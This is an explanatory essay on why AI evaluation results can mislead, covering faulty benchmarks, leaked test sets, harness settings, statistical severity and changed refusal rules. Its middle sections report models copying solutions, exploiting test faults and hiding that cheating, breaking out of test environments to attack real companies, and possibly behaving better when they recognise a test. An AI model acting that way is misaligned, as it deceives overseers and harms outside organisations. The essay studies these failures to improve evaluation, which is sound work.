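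Anyone can confirm such faults by reading the description and the tests, whatever score a model got. But the 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid. Having three experts per problem did not prevent these faults when OpenAI compiled the set in 2024.

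Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, since those produce passes. OpenAI had reason to suspect some passes, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included information from later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which suggests that these were in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark instead of dropping the 82 faulty problems and announcing a higher score.

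It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the procedure:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks.
2. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total.
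3. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they read the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

This audit looked for faults that could make a correct solution fail, and also for tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose thin tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The engineers didn't review the 445 unflagged tasks, so they couldn't catch any faults the filter missed there.

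The totals alone show that the passes needed checking. The best reported score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the successes were on broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 were. Some of these successes may be genuine, since a model can guess an unstated requirement, but others may come from tests that check too little or from looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

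Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the solution, rather than worked it out, in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to past changes and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Counting the retrieved solutions as failures would have cut it to about 32%. The model could apparently solve many of the problems whose solutions it had retrieved, and Cursor could learn this only by rerunning it under the new conditions.

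OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and noted that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. That would happen here if someone treated a model's failure on a broken task as proof that it lacked a skill.

### An audit that found what a sample had missed

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, is a collection of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI first had experts recheck a random subsample, and they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI released version 2 the following month. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350.

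A random sample is a sound way to choose what to review, but it doesn't help if the reviewers can't see the errors. The invented developer's sample of 100 passes has the same weakness. If its reviewers find no faulty prompts, the rule of three applies only to faults they would have recognised. The developer can test the reviewers by slipping in a few prompts with known faults and counting how many they catch.

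Epoch AI kept version 1 of FrontierMath available and added version 2 scores for some notable models, including recent Claude Opus models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. So the old version had understated the models' ability without greatly favouring any of them. A safety argument that relied on the ranking would barely change, but one that needed the models to score below a fixed level might fail. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is another reason to publish the changes so that anyone can check them.

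### Mistakes in the analysis

A test can have perfect items and still give a wrong result because of the calculations that follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do by themselves, estimates models' "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

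P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, which is one half when t equals h.

Until March 2026, METR's program also subtracted a penalty of β² when it fitted each curve, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, so it gives a longer horizon. METR (2026) says correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR recalculated the results for all the models, and the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the date of the correction. The fault was in the equation, so a statistician could have found it without knowing which models benefited.

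Other choices are harder to call right or wrong. METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 using all its tasks, and 7 hours 11 minutes using only the tasks it has never published. METR considers both approaches reasonable. When it recalculated as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then drop more steeply.

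Suppose a developer had claimed that a model was safe because its time horizon was under 8 hours. By METR's figures, Opus 4.6 would fail this test if its horizon were calculated from all the tasks, but pass if it were calculated from only the private ones. A developer that chose the private tasks after seeing both results could defend the choice on technical grounds and still be protecting its claim. It should therefore choose the tasks and the method of calculation when it chooses the threshold.

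Cheating can make the difference even larger. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the instructions prohibited. METR (2026) gives three estimates, depending on how one handles those attempts.

| How the scorer treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
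| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Its standard rule at least wasn't invented for this result, and it makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the task as set. But it also gives the lowest horizon, which is the most convenient for an inability argument. A model that gets around a test hasn't shown that it can do the intended task, but it has shown an ability that may matter for safety. Leaving out the attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

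METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research work. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

People can also blame a test that a system has passed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse behaviour too. METR added that much better behaviour from a future model could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. This may be true, but a critic who uses it to dismiss every good result makes the claim of danger impossible to refute. The critic needs to say what would show that a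 model is hiding something. METR thinks that finding this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't usually get before a release.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI ran the model on the public games, it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with one that kept the reasoning and summarised long records.

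This is a fairly good way to blame a test. OpenAI identified the settings, showed that they differed from those in its products, and tested the same model on the same games. The results from its own harness were better evidence of what customers could get from the model, but they don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than competitors' models, which might also have improved with settings designed for them.

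ARC Prize now reports results with both kinds of harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that the newer model GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. With OpenAI's own memory management features, the model scores up to 99.9%. It scores 96.7% with those features even when its reasoning setting is "none", well above its best result with the standard harness.

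TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

A developer can't use a score of 62.7% to show that a model lacks an ability when its own product gives users the model with the settings that produce 99.9%. The standard harness is a better starting point for testing the claim that Astra is no more capable than a competitor.

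The invented developer could make the same mistake by correcting its test prompts and releasing version 4.3 on the same day. If version 4.2 failed 3.0% of the old prompts and version 4.3 fails 1.2% of the new ones, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the chatbot. The developer should also run version 4.2 on the new test and version 4.3 on the old one. If version 4.2 also fails 1.2% of the new prompts, all the improvement came from changing the test.

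### A correct test of the wrong thing

Even if every label and calculation is right, a benchmark may not measure the harm that people care about. In their review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues criticise chains of proxies, in which a benchmark counts refusals and readers take the result as a measure of harm in the world. Halving a toxicity score, they note, doesn't necessarily halve the harm. They also found that:

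- 170 benchmarks (81%) test only for risks that people already know about, usually with fixed prompts
- 72 (34%) say which risks they leave out
- 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of these give a principled reason for their scale.

A developer can therefore respond to almost any bad score by saying that the benchmark doesn't measure real harm, often with some justification. But the same objection applies to good scores. If the developer of the invented chatbot had advertised a pass on the same test last year, it would have to withdraw that advertisement when it rejected the test.

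The review also contains arithmetic errors. To estimate how often users meet each kind of harmful answer, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Their figures give about 1.5 in 1,000 queries for violence and extremism, but they print 11.5. For sexual content, they print 1.2 instead of about 9. Their argument that exposure can differ greatly even when refusal rates are similar survives, because the corrected rates for sexual content and self-harm still differ by a factor of hundreds. To reject the argument, a critic would need to show that the errors affect its conclusion, just as the developer needs to show that a fault in a test would change its result.

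### "The evaluation was misconfigured"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six such runs out of 141,006. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic said a "configuration error" had given the models access to the open internet. PBS adds that the models had been given a fictional scenario in which they had to break into another machine on the network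 and retrieve hidden information.

It is easy to check whether a wrong setting let the models online. But people can easily slip from that explanation to the claim that the models would have behaved well if the settings had been right. The table separates three explanations people might have in mind.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A wrong setting gave the models internet access | The records show a connection that the testers didn't intend |
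| The wrong setting was the only problem | Models stay within the task when testers give them internet access on purpose |
| The models took real systems for part of the exercise | Models leave outside systems alone when they know which ones are real |

Closing the connection will prevent similar incidents, but it won't test the second or third explanation. A model that can't reach the internet can't attack anybody there, however it would behave with access.

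The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally provided a better test of whether wrong settings were the only problem. From 25 to 28 July, it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and that the models did not break out of their test environments. AISI nevertheless found 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In a passage Willison quotes from its technical report, AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no harm.

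Models went beyond their task in 8% of runs (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%), although the testers had intended them to have internet access. This counts strongly against the idea that models misbehave only when someone has opened a connection by mistake. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If the seven models had equal numbers of runs and were equally likely to misbehave, the chance that one of them would account for nine of the ten runs with misbehavior would be less than one in 500,000. Differences between models therefore probably matter as well as the settings.

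The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's narrower explanation of its own three incidents, which may have begun with a wrong setting, as the company said. It also doesn't show how the public versions behave with their filters on. The difference between 10 runs in 122 and 6 in 141,006 doesn't mean that AISI's models were thousands of times more dangerous, because the models and tasks differed, and a run without internet access could not have led to an incident of this kind. A fair comparison would count only runs in which a model could reach outside systems.

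AISI is uncertain how far the models recognised they were dealing with real people, so the third explanation remains possible. Evaluators could test it in a closed copy of a network, where nobody outside can be harmed. They would tell half the models which systems belong to the exercise and give the other half only the fictional scenario. If both groups went out of bounds equally often, confusion about the boundaries would be a poor explanation.

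The developer has to say before a test which settings are correct, and then accept what the model does under them. If any set-up in which a model misbehaves counts as misconfigured, no result could show that misconfiguration is the wrong explanation. A defender might say that AISI's evaluation was misconfigured too, because nobody should give a model internet access with its filters off. That may be good advice to testers, but the developer needs to have ruled out those settings beforehand.

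After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a new test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, so a single faulty environment could no longer explain the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The fewer independent trials OpenAI ran, the higher Astra's true rate could be, and the result would also be weaker evidence if OpenAI had trained Astra on situations very like those in the test.

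## When the system is repaired and tested again

If the test was sound, the invented developer has to repair its chatbot. Suppose it retrains version 4.2 on the 30 prompts it failed and calls the result version 4.3. The new version fails on none of the original 1,000 prompts. An outside evaluator then writes 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, and version 4.3 fails on 24 of them. The failure rate is 2.4% (95% confidence interval about 1.6% to 3.5%). Under the developer's own rule, 20 failures are enough to withdraw the 1% claim.

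The perfect score on the old prompts is weak evidence because the developer used them to build version 4.3, so they lack use-novelty. The retraining may have fixed the fault, or it may only have taught the chatbot 30 answers. The results on the fresh prompts suggest that it only taught the answers. If the retraining had no effect on responses to prompts outside the training set, failures would still drop from 30 to 24 or fewer by chance about one time in five.

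### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, makes Popper's idea of a severe test more exact. Data support a hypothesis only if

1. the hypothesis agrees with the data, and
2. the hypothesis would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false.

The probability in the second condition is the severity with which the hypothesis has passed. Severity, like Popper's corroboration, is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Mayo calls a pass with low severity "bad evidence, no test" in her 2018 book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*.

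The table applies both conditions to the claim that version 4.3 fails on at most 1% of requests. The last row adds a result the developer would have liked. All the numbers are invented.

| Result | Agrees with the claim? | Chance of a result this good if the true rate were just over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures on the original 1,000 prompts | Yes | Close to 100%, if the chatbot has learnt the 30 prompts and answers the rest as before |
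| 24 failures on 1,000 fresh prompts | No | The claim has already failed the first condition |
| 4 failures on 1,000 fresh prompts | Yes | About 3% |

Only the last result would be strong evidence for the claim, which would then have passed with a severity of about 97%. The same reasoning applies to claims that the failure rate is above some level. If the true rate were 1%, an evaluator would see 24 or more failures only about once in 10,000 tests, so the claim that the rate is above 1% has passed a very severe test. The claim that it is above 2% has passed with a severity of only about 79%, so the evaluator should make it more cautiously.

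Some statisticians deny that severity matters once the results are in. Mayo's main opponents are van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who prefer the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If the 1,000 answers were independent, a careless user of this method could compare only a failure rate of 1% with the old rate of 3% and get the absurd answer that a clean run on the old prompts favours 1% by about 700 million to one. The comparison omits the hypothesis that the chatbot has learnt 30 answers and is otherwise unchanged, which also makes a clean run likely. Mayo objects more generally that a hypothesis can do much better than one rival and still be poorly tested, because other rivals remain. A careful Bayesian would include the missing hypothesis and agree that the clean run shows very little.

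*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* objects that if "very probably" means a fixed probability, such as 95%, the verdicts need not converge on the truth as tests get larger. They do converge if the required probability rises suitably with the size of the test, so an evaluator with 100,000 prompts should require a higher probability than an evaluator with 1,000.

### Testing until a version passes

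Fresh prompts are less useful if the developer can keep testing until it gets a good result. Under the 20-failure rule, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2.8% ought to fail but has roughly a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. The probability that it fails ten independent tests in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. By the fourteenth test, it is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

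This figure changes if the tests are not independent. If all ten use the same prompts and the chatbot always gives the same answers, they amount to one test, and the chance of a pass stays at 5%. If the tests share only some prompts, the chance will usually fall between 5% and 40%. It can't exceed 50%, which it would reach if passing one test ruled out passing any other.

These figures assume that the chatbot stays the same. If a developer retrains it on its failures after every attempt and then reuses the same prompts, its chance of passing rises each time. It may eventually be certain to pass even if it is hardly any safer in use.

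An evaluator who expects to test the same chatbot ten times can make each test stricter. If an unsafe chatbot has at most a 0.5% chance of passing each test, it has at most a 5% chance of passing at least one of the ten, whether or not the tests are independent. This correction requires someone to count the attempts, which is one reason to register tests in advance. Mayo's opponents might reply that the correction is unnecessary if all ten results are part of the evidence, because the nine failures already count against the chatbot. That reply doesn't apply to customers who hear only that the chatbot passed the tenth test.

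Chance also affects what a test shows about individual prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small models each answered 5,694 safety prompts five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. Of the prompts with no failures in the first run, 16.0% produced at least one in the second for one model, and 3.8% for the other. The overall share of harmful answers hardly changed. A short test can therefore estimate the failure rate well but still wrongly identify some prompts as safe. If the invented evaluator sent each old prompt only once after the repair, the clean result doesn't even show that the developer has fixed all 30.

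### How a test set leaks

A developer can fit a system to test prompts without ever training on them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study adaptive data analysis, in which people choose each new analysis after seeing earlier results from the same data. They illustrate the danger with a simulation:

1. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label. Nobody could predict the labels with a true accuracy better than 50%.
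2. An imaginary analyst trained on half the records and held out the other half.
3. The analyst looked for numbers that seemed to predict the label, and kept those for which the held-out records showed the same pattern.
4. The analyst combined 500 of them into one predictor and tested it on the held-out records again.

The predictor seemed to be right more than 63% of the time. The analyst had learned a little about the held-out records from each check in the third step, and the predictor combined 500 of these small pieces of information.

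Total scores alone can reveal enough about a test's answers to inflate later results. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) consider Kaggle competitions, in which people submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Someone who knows nothing about the answers can submit many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keep the sets that get more than half right, and then answer each question the way most of those sets did. The final entry does well on the questions used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on any others. With k submissions and n questions, the inflation in the score grows like √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large.

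This can happen without cheating. If the invented developer tries 200 slightly different ways of retraining, measures each on the same 1,000 prompts and keeps the one that scores best, it selects partly for luck on those prompts.

### Rationing the feedback

The simplest remedy is to tell the developer less about the results. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts can come in only 1,024 (2¹⁰) different sequences. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a test would mislead with probability at most β for any system chosen beforehand, then the probability is at most 2ᵏ × β for a system chosen after seeing k yes-or-no answers.

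In the invented test, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing, with fewer than 20 failures. If the developer has learned only whether each of ten earlier versions passed, an eleventh version with the same failure rate still has at most a 0.03% chance of passing. For a true failure rate of 3%, the chance without any earlier results is about 2%, and multiplying it by 1,024 gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the developer sees the result for every prompt, it may receive 1,000 yes-or-no answers from a single test, and the bound is then above 100% for the 5% chatbot too.

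Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout gives more detailed feedback. It requires a practice set, which the developer may study freely, and a held-out set, which only an algorithm called Thresholdout may use. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses how far the scores on the two sets may differ, and a budget for the number of times the algorithm may reveal a bigger difference.
2. The developer submits a system, and the algorithm compares its two scores. It adds some random noise to the permitted difference.
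3. If the scores differ by less than that, the algorithm reports the practice score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm reports the held-out score with noise added, and takes one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise makes it hard to learn anything about a particular held-out item. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from fitting the predictor to the held-out records. It can answer very many questions, but only if few of them draw on its budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

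Thresholdout may be too coarse for a 1% safety claim. Dwork and colleagues set the permitted difference at 4 percentage points in their simulation. Suppose the old 1,000 prompts are the practice set and the fresh prompts are held out. Version 4.3 fails on 0% of the old prompts and 2.4% of the fresh ones, so Thresholdout with the same setting could report a failure rate of 0%. The evaluator would need a much smaller permitted difference and less noise, and therefore many more prompts.

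Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. The evaluator chooses a step, say one percentage point, and then treats each new system in the same way:

1. Measure its failure rate on the held-out items.
2. If the rate beats the best published figure by more than one step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best figure again.

If four versions of the invented chatbot fail on 3.0%, 2.8%, 3.3% and 1.7% of the prompts, the developer sees 3%, 3%, 3% and 2%. It can't tell that the second version did slightly better than the third, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck. The published figure can also improve only about 100 times, which limits how much anyone can learn from it.

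The Ladder's worst-case error grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than an ordinary leaderboard's. But for ten versions and 1,000 prompts, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a worst-case error of about 20 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor. The actual error would probably be much smaller, but a guarantee that loose can't support a 1% claim. Participants can also get round the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. When a developer wants only a few retests, the evaluator may find it easier to write new prompts each time.

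### Do scores fall on new items?

Reusing test data often does less harm in practice than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions and found little overfitting (fitting a system to the peculiarities of particular data). They suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their last one are in effect using the Ladder.

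*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence. Researchers had been using two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to collect new images from the same sources and tested old and new models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost the same order as before.

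They divide such a fall into three parts:

- an adaptivity gap, because researchers have fitted their models to the old test
- a distribution gap, because the new items are systematically harder or easier
- a gap due to chance in sampling the new items.

With thousands of test images, the falls in accuracy were too large to be due to chance. Each extra point of accuracy on the old tests went with an extra 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, so the more accurate models lost less. Tuning to the old tests should have hurt the later models most, since researchers had years of earlier results to tune them against. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the falls to the new images being slightly harder.

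A stable ranking doesn't support a claim about a level, such as "at most 1%", and here the level changed a lot. The invented developer also went further than tuning a model against test scores by training directly on 30 of the prompts. The evaluator can check whether the fresh prompts are harder by also giving them to version 4.2, as after any change of test. If version 4.2 fails on 8% of them, the repair helped a great deal, even though the repaired version's 2.4% failure rate is still too high.

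Recent safety tests of language models leave the same ambiguity. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates a 2024 collection of harmful requests and compares 14 models on the old and new English prompts, using the same automatic grader. A model scores 1 for refusing, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for complying. The average score fell by only 0.06, but DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62, which took Kimi K2 from fourth place to ninth. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, but on the new set, at least, filters in front of the models blocked every prompt, so those scores don't measure the models themselves. The researchers tried to write more effective prompts, so the falls don't show that the models had become familiar with the old ones.

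Guardrails, the separate classifiers that detect and block harmful requests, can do much worse on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, and the largest was from 91.0% to 33.8%. But many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research, so they differed from the public ones in type as well as age. Young's prompt counts also don't add up, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

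MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, designed a safety test that avoids most of this ambiguity. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one, while MLCommons keeps the other for official tests. The two sets should be equally hard, so if a model does much better on the practice set, familiarity with those prompts is the likely reason. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

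When an evaluator sends a secret prompt to a company's model, the company may keep a record of it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) demonstrates a way to avoid this with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model ran in a protected computing environment, and AVERI, the organisation carrying out the test, encrypted the prompts and evaluated the answers. The prompts came from the AILuminate reserve, and no model had processed them before. Because the prompts stay confidential, an evaluator can reuse them after a repair without the developer having trained on them.

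Tests of knowledge and ability show that familiarity sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all:

- *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduce whole test questions and their answers. A base model is one that has not yet had its final training, so a developer who starts from someone else's may inherit a leak without knowing it.
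- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers wrote a private twin of a public question-answering test and checked statistically that the two matched. Some of the 20 models scored up to 16 points higher on the public version, though small differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.
- *GIM* (2026) compares ability estimates from public and private questions for 47 model configurations. They correlate at about 0.97, with no sign that any model's public score is inflated.
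- In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models got 68.3% of the public questions right and 72.0% of the held-out ones. The researchers say that this is not a test for leaks.
- In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, rankings from public question-answering data alone correlate at 0.877 with rankings that include internal data. Models still move by 4.2 places on average, perhaps partly because the internal questions are different.

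An outsider therefore can't correct a public score by subtracting a standard allowance for familiarity. Someone has to measure the gap for each model and test.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may detect that a prompt comes from a test even if it has never seen that prompt before. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, it can pass on new prompts and then fail with customers.

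Suppose the chatbot correctly classifies 80% of test prompts as tests but also misclassifies 20% of real requests as tests. It refuses whatever it classifies as a test, and otherwise gives prohibited help 5% of the time. The evaluator will find a failure rate of 1%, while the rate in real use is 4%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only measure the misleading 1% more precisely. In Mayo's terms, the 1% claim agrees with the data but has not passed a severe test. Repairing the chatbot by retraining it on old test prompts may make the problem worse, because this may teach it to refuse whatever looks like a test.

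Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports their best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. Each figure is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

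*EvalDetectBench* identifies two weaknesses in this method. Needham and colleagues assumed that one set of questions would work equally well for every model, and that it didn't matter which model had written the transcripts. Both assumptions affected the results, and the newer benchmark corrects for the second. If different models wrote the test and real transcripts, a model might score well just by recognising a writing style.

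*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The probe scored above 0.7, on the same scale, in all six models. A probe may pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their length, and a model doesn't necessarily act on a difference it represents. Both experiments show that models could treat tests differently, but they don't show that models do.

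Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions in writing that it may be in a test, but *EvalDetectBench* treats this count as a lower bound. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time, but they may still be aware of it. Recalculating the failure rate without the answers that mention a test would therefore correct only part of the problem.

A more promising correction is to make the test harder to recognise. The evaluator could take prompts from real conversations, with the customers' permission, and send them through the public website. It could then ask the chatbot to distinguish these prompts from ordinary requests. A score near 0.5, about what guessing would give, would be reassuring unless the chatbot had a reason to hide that it could distinguish them.

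An evaluator with access to the model's internal workings could instead suppress the activity that a probe associates with tests and rerun the prompts. If failures increased, the model's awareness of being tested might have been hiding them, but the suppression might also have damaged its ability to refuse. For comparison, the evaluator should therefore also suppress unrelated activity to the same degree. If failures didn't increase, the evaluator would still need to show that the suppression had reduced the model's awareness of being tested.

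The most direct check is to grade a random sample of real requests after release, using the same definition of failure. If version 4.3 failed on 1% of fresh test prompts and 4% of similar requests from customers, the test was misleading, whether or not awareness was the reason. If the rates were about the same, anyone who claimed the chatbot was hiding a much higher failure rate would have to withdraw the claim.

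## When the refusal rules are rewritten

The invented developer could rewrite the rule that its chatbot broke instead of retraining the chatbot. The new rule would allow the general explanations of password theft that security courses give. The developer finds that 200 of the 1,000 prompts ask only for such explanations, and that these prompts account for 22 of the 30 failures. Excluding them leaves 8 failures in 800 prompts, or 1.0%. Version 4.2 now seems to meet the 1% claim, although nobody has changed the chatbot or sent it another prompt.

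The argument from security courses may be good, and anyone could have made it before the test. But the developer drew the new boundary after seeing which answers had failed, so the 1.0% lacks use-novelty. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.0%. By Popper's rule on altered definitions, the developer has made a new claim, and testing it requires fresh prompts.

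Suppose the chatbot refused the other 178 of the 200 reclassified prompts. Those refusals were correct under the old rule, but under the new one the chatbot should have helped, so it wrongly refused 89% of these requests. The developer can't fairly use the new rule to excuse 22 answers without also admitting to 178 mistakes. If the developer has only made claims about harmful help, though, nobody will ask about the wrong refusals.

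### Four changes to a rule

The table shows how four common changes affect the potential falsifiers of the invented claim.

| Change | Example | No longer counts against the claim | Newly counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the prohibited class | Permit general explanations of password theft | An explanation of how thieves guess passwords | Nothing |
| Adding an exception | Permit more for security staff whose identity the developer has checked | Working help for those staff | Nothing, unless the developer also claims that impostors will fail the check |
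| Patching one known failure | Block requests disguised as bedtime stories | Nothing | Nothing, because the claim already ruled out such help |
| Replacing "did it refuse?" with "was the answer harmful?" | Permit safe partial answers | A harmless answer to a prohibited request | A refusal that gives away useful details anyway |

Narrowing the class always costs the claim some content, which is acceptable if the developer admits it, as in the Welsh example.

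Exceptions to refusal rules often depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two levels of access to its cybersecurity models for "approved defenders", and Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. A safety claim with such an exception relies on the identity checks, so evaluators should test those too, for example by applying under a false name. As with Lakatos's exception-barring, the developer may never find out why the rule fails in the cases it excepts.

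Patching the refusal rules changes the system without changing the safety claim. Customers learn little from the patch about whether the system will resist the next trick for getting around the rules. Lakatos made a similar criticism of series of theories that are patched after each failure without predicting anything new.

People seem to care more about whether an answer was harmful than whether the chatbot refused. Refusal also comes in degrees. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer to a complete shutdown, in which the model scolds the user or ends the conversation. On the second step, the model may decline the exact request but offer a useful safe alternative. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a refusal or as help.

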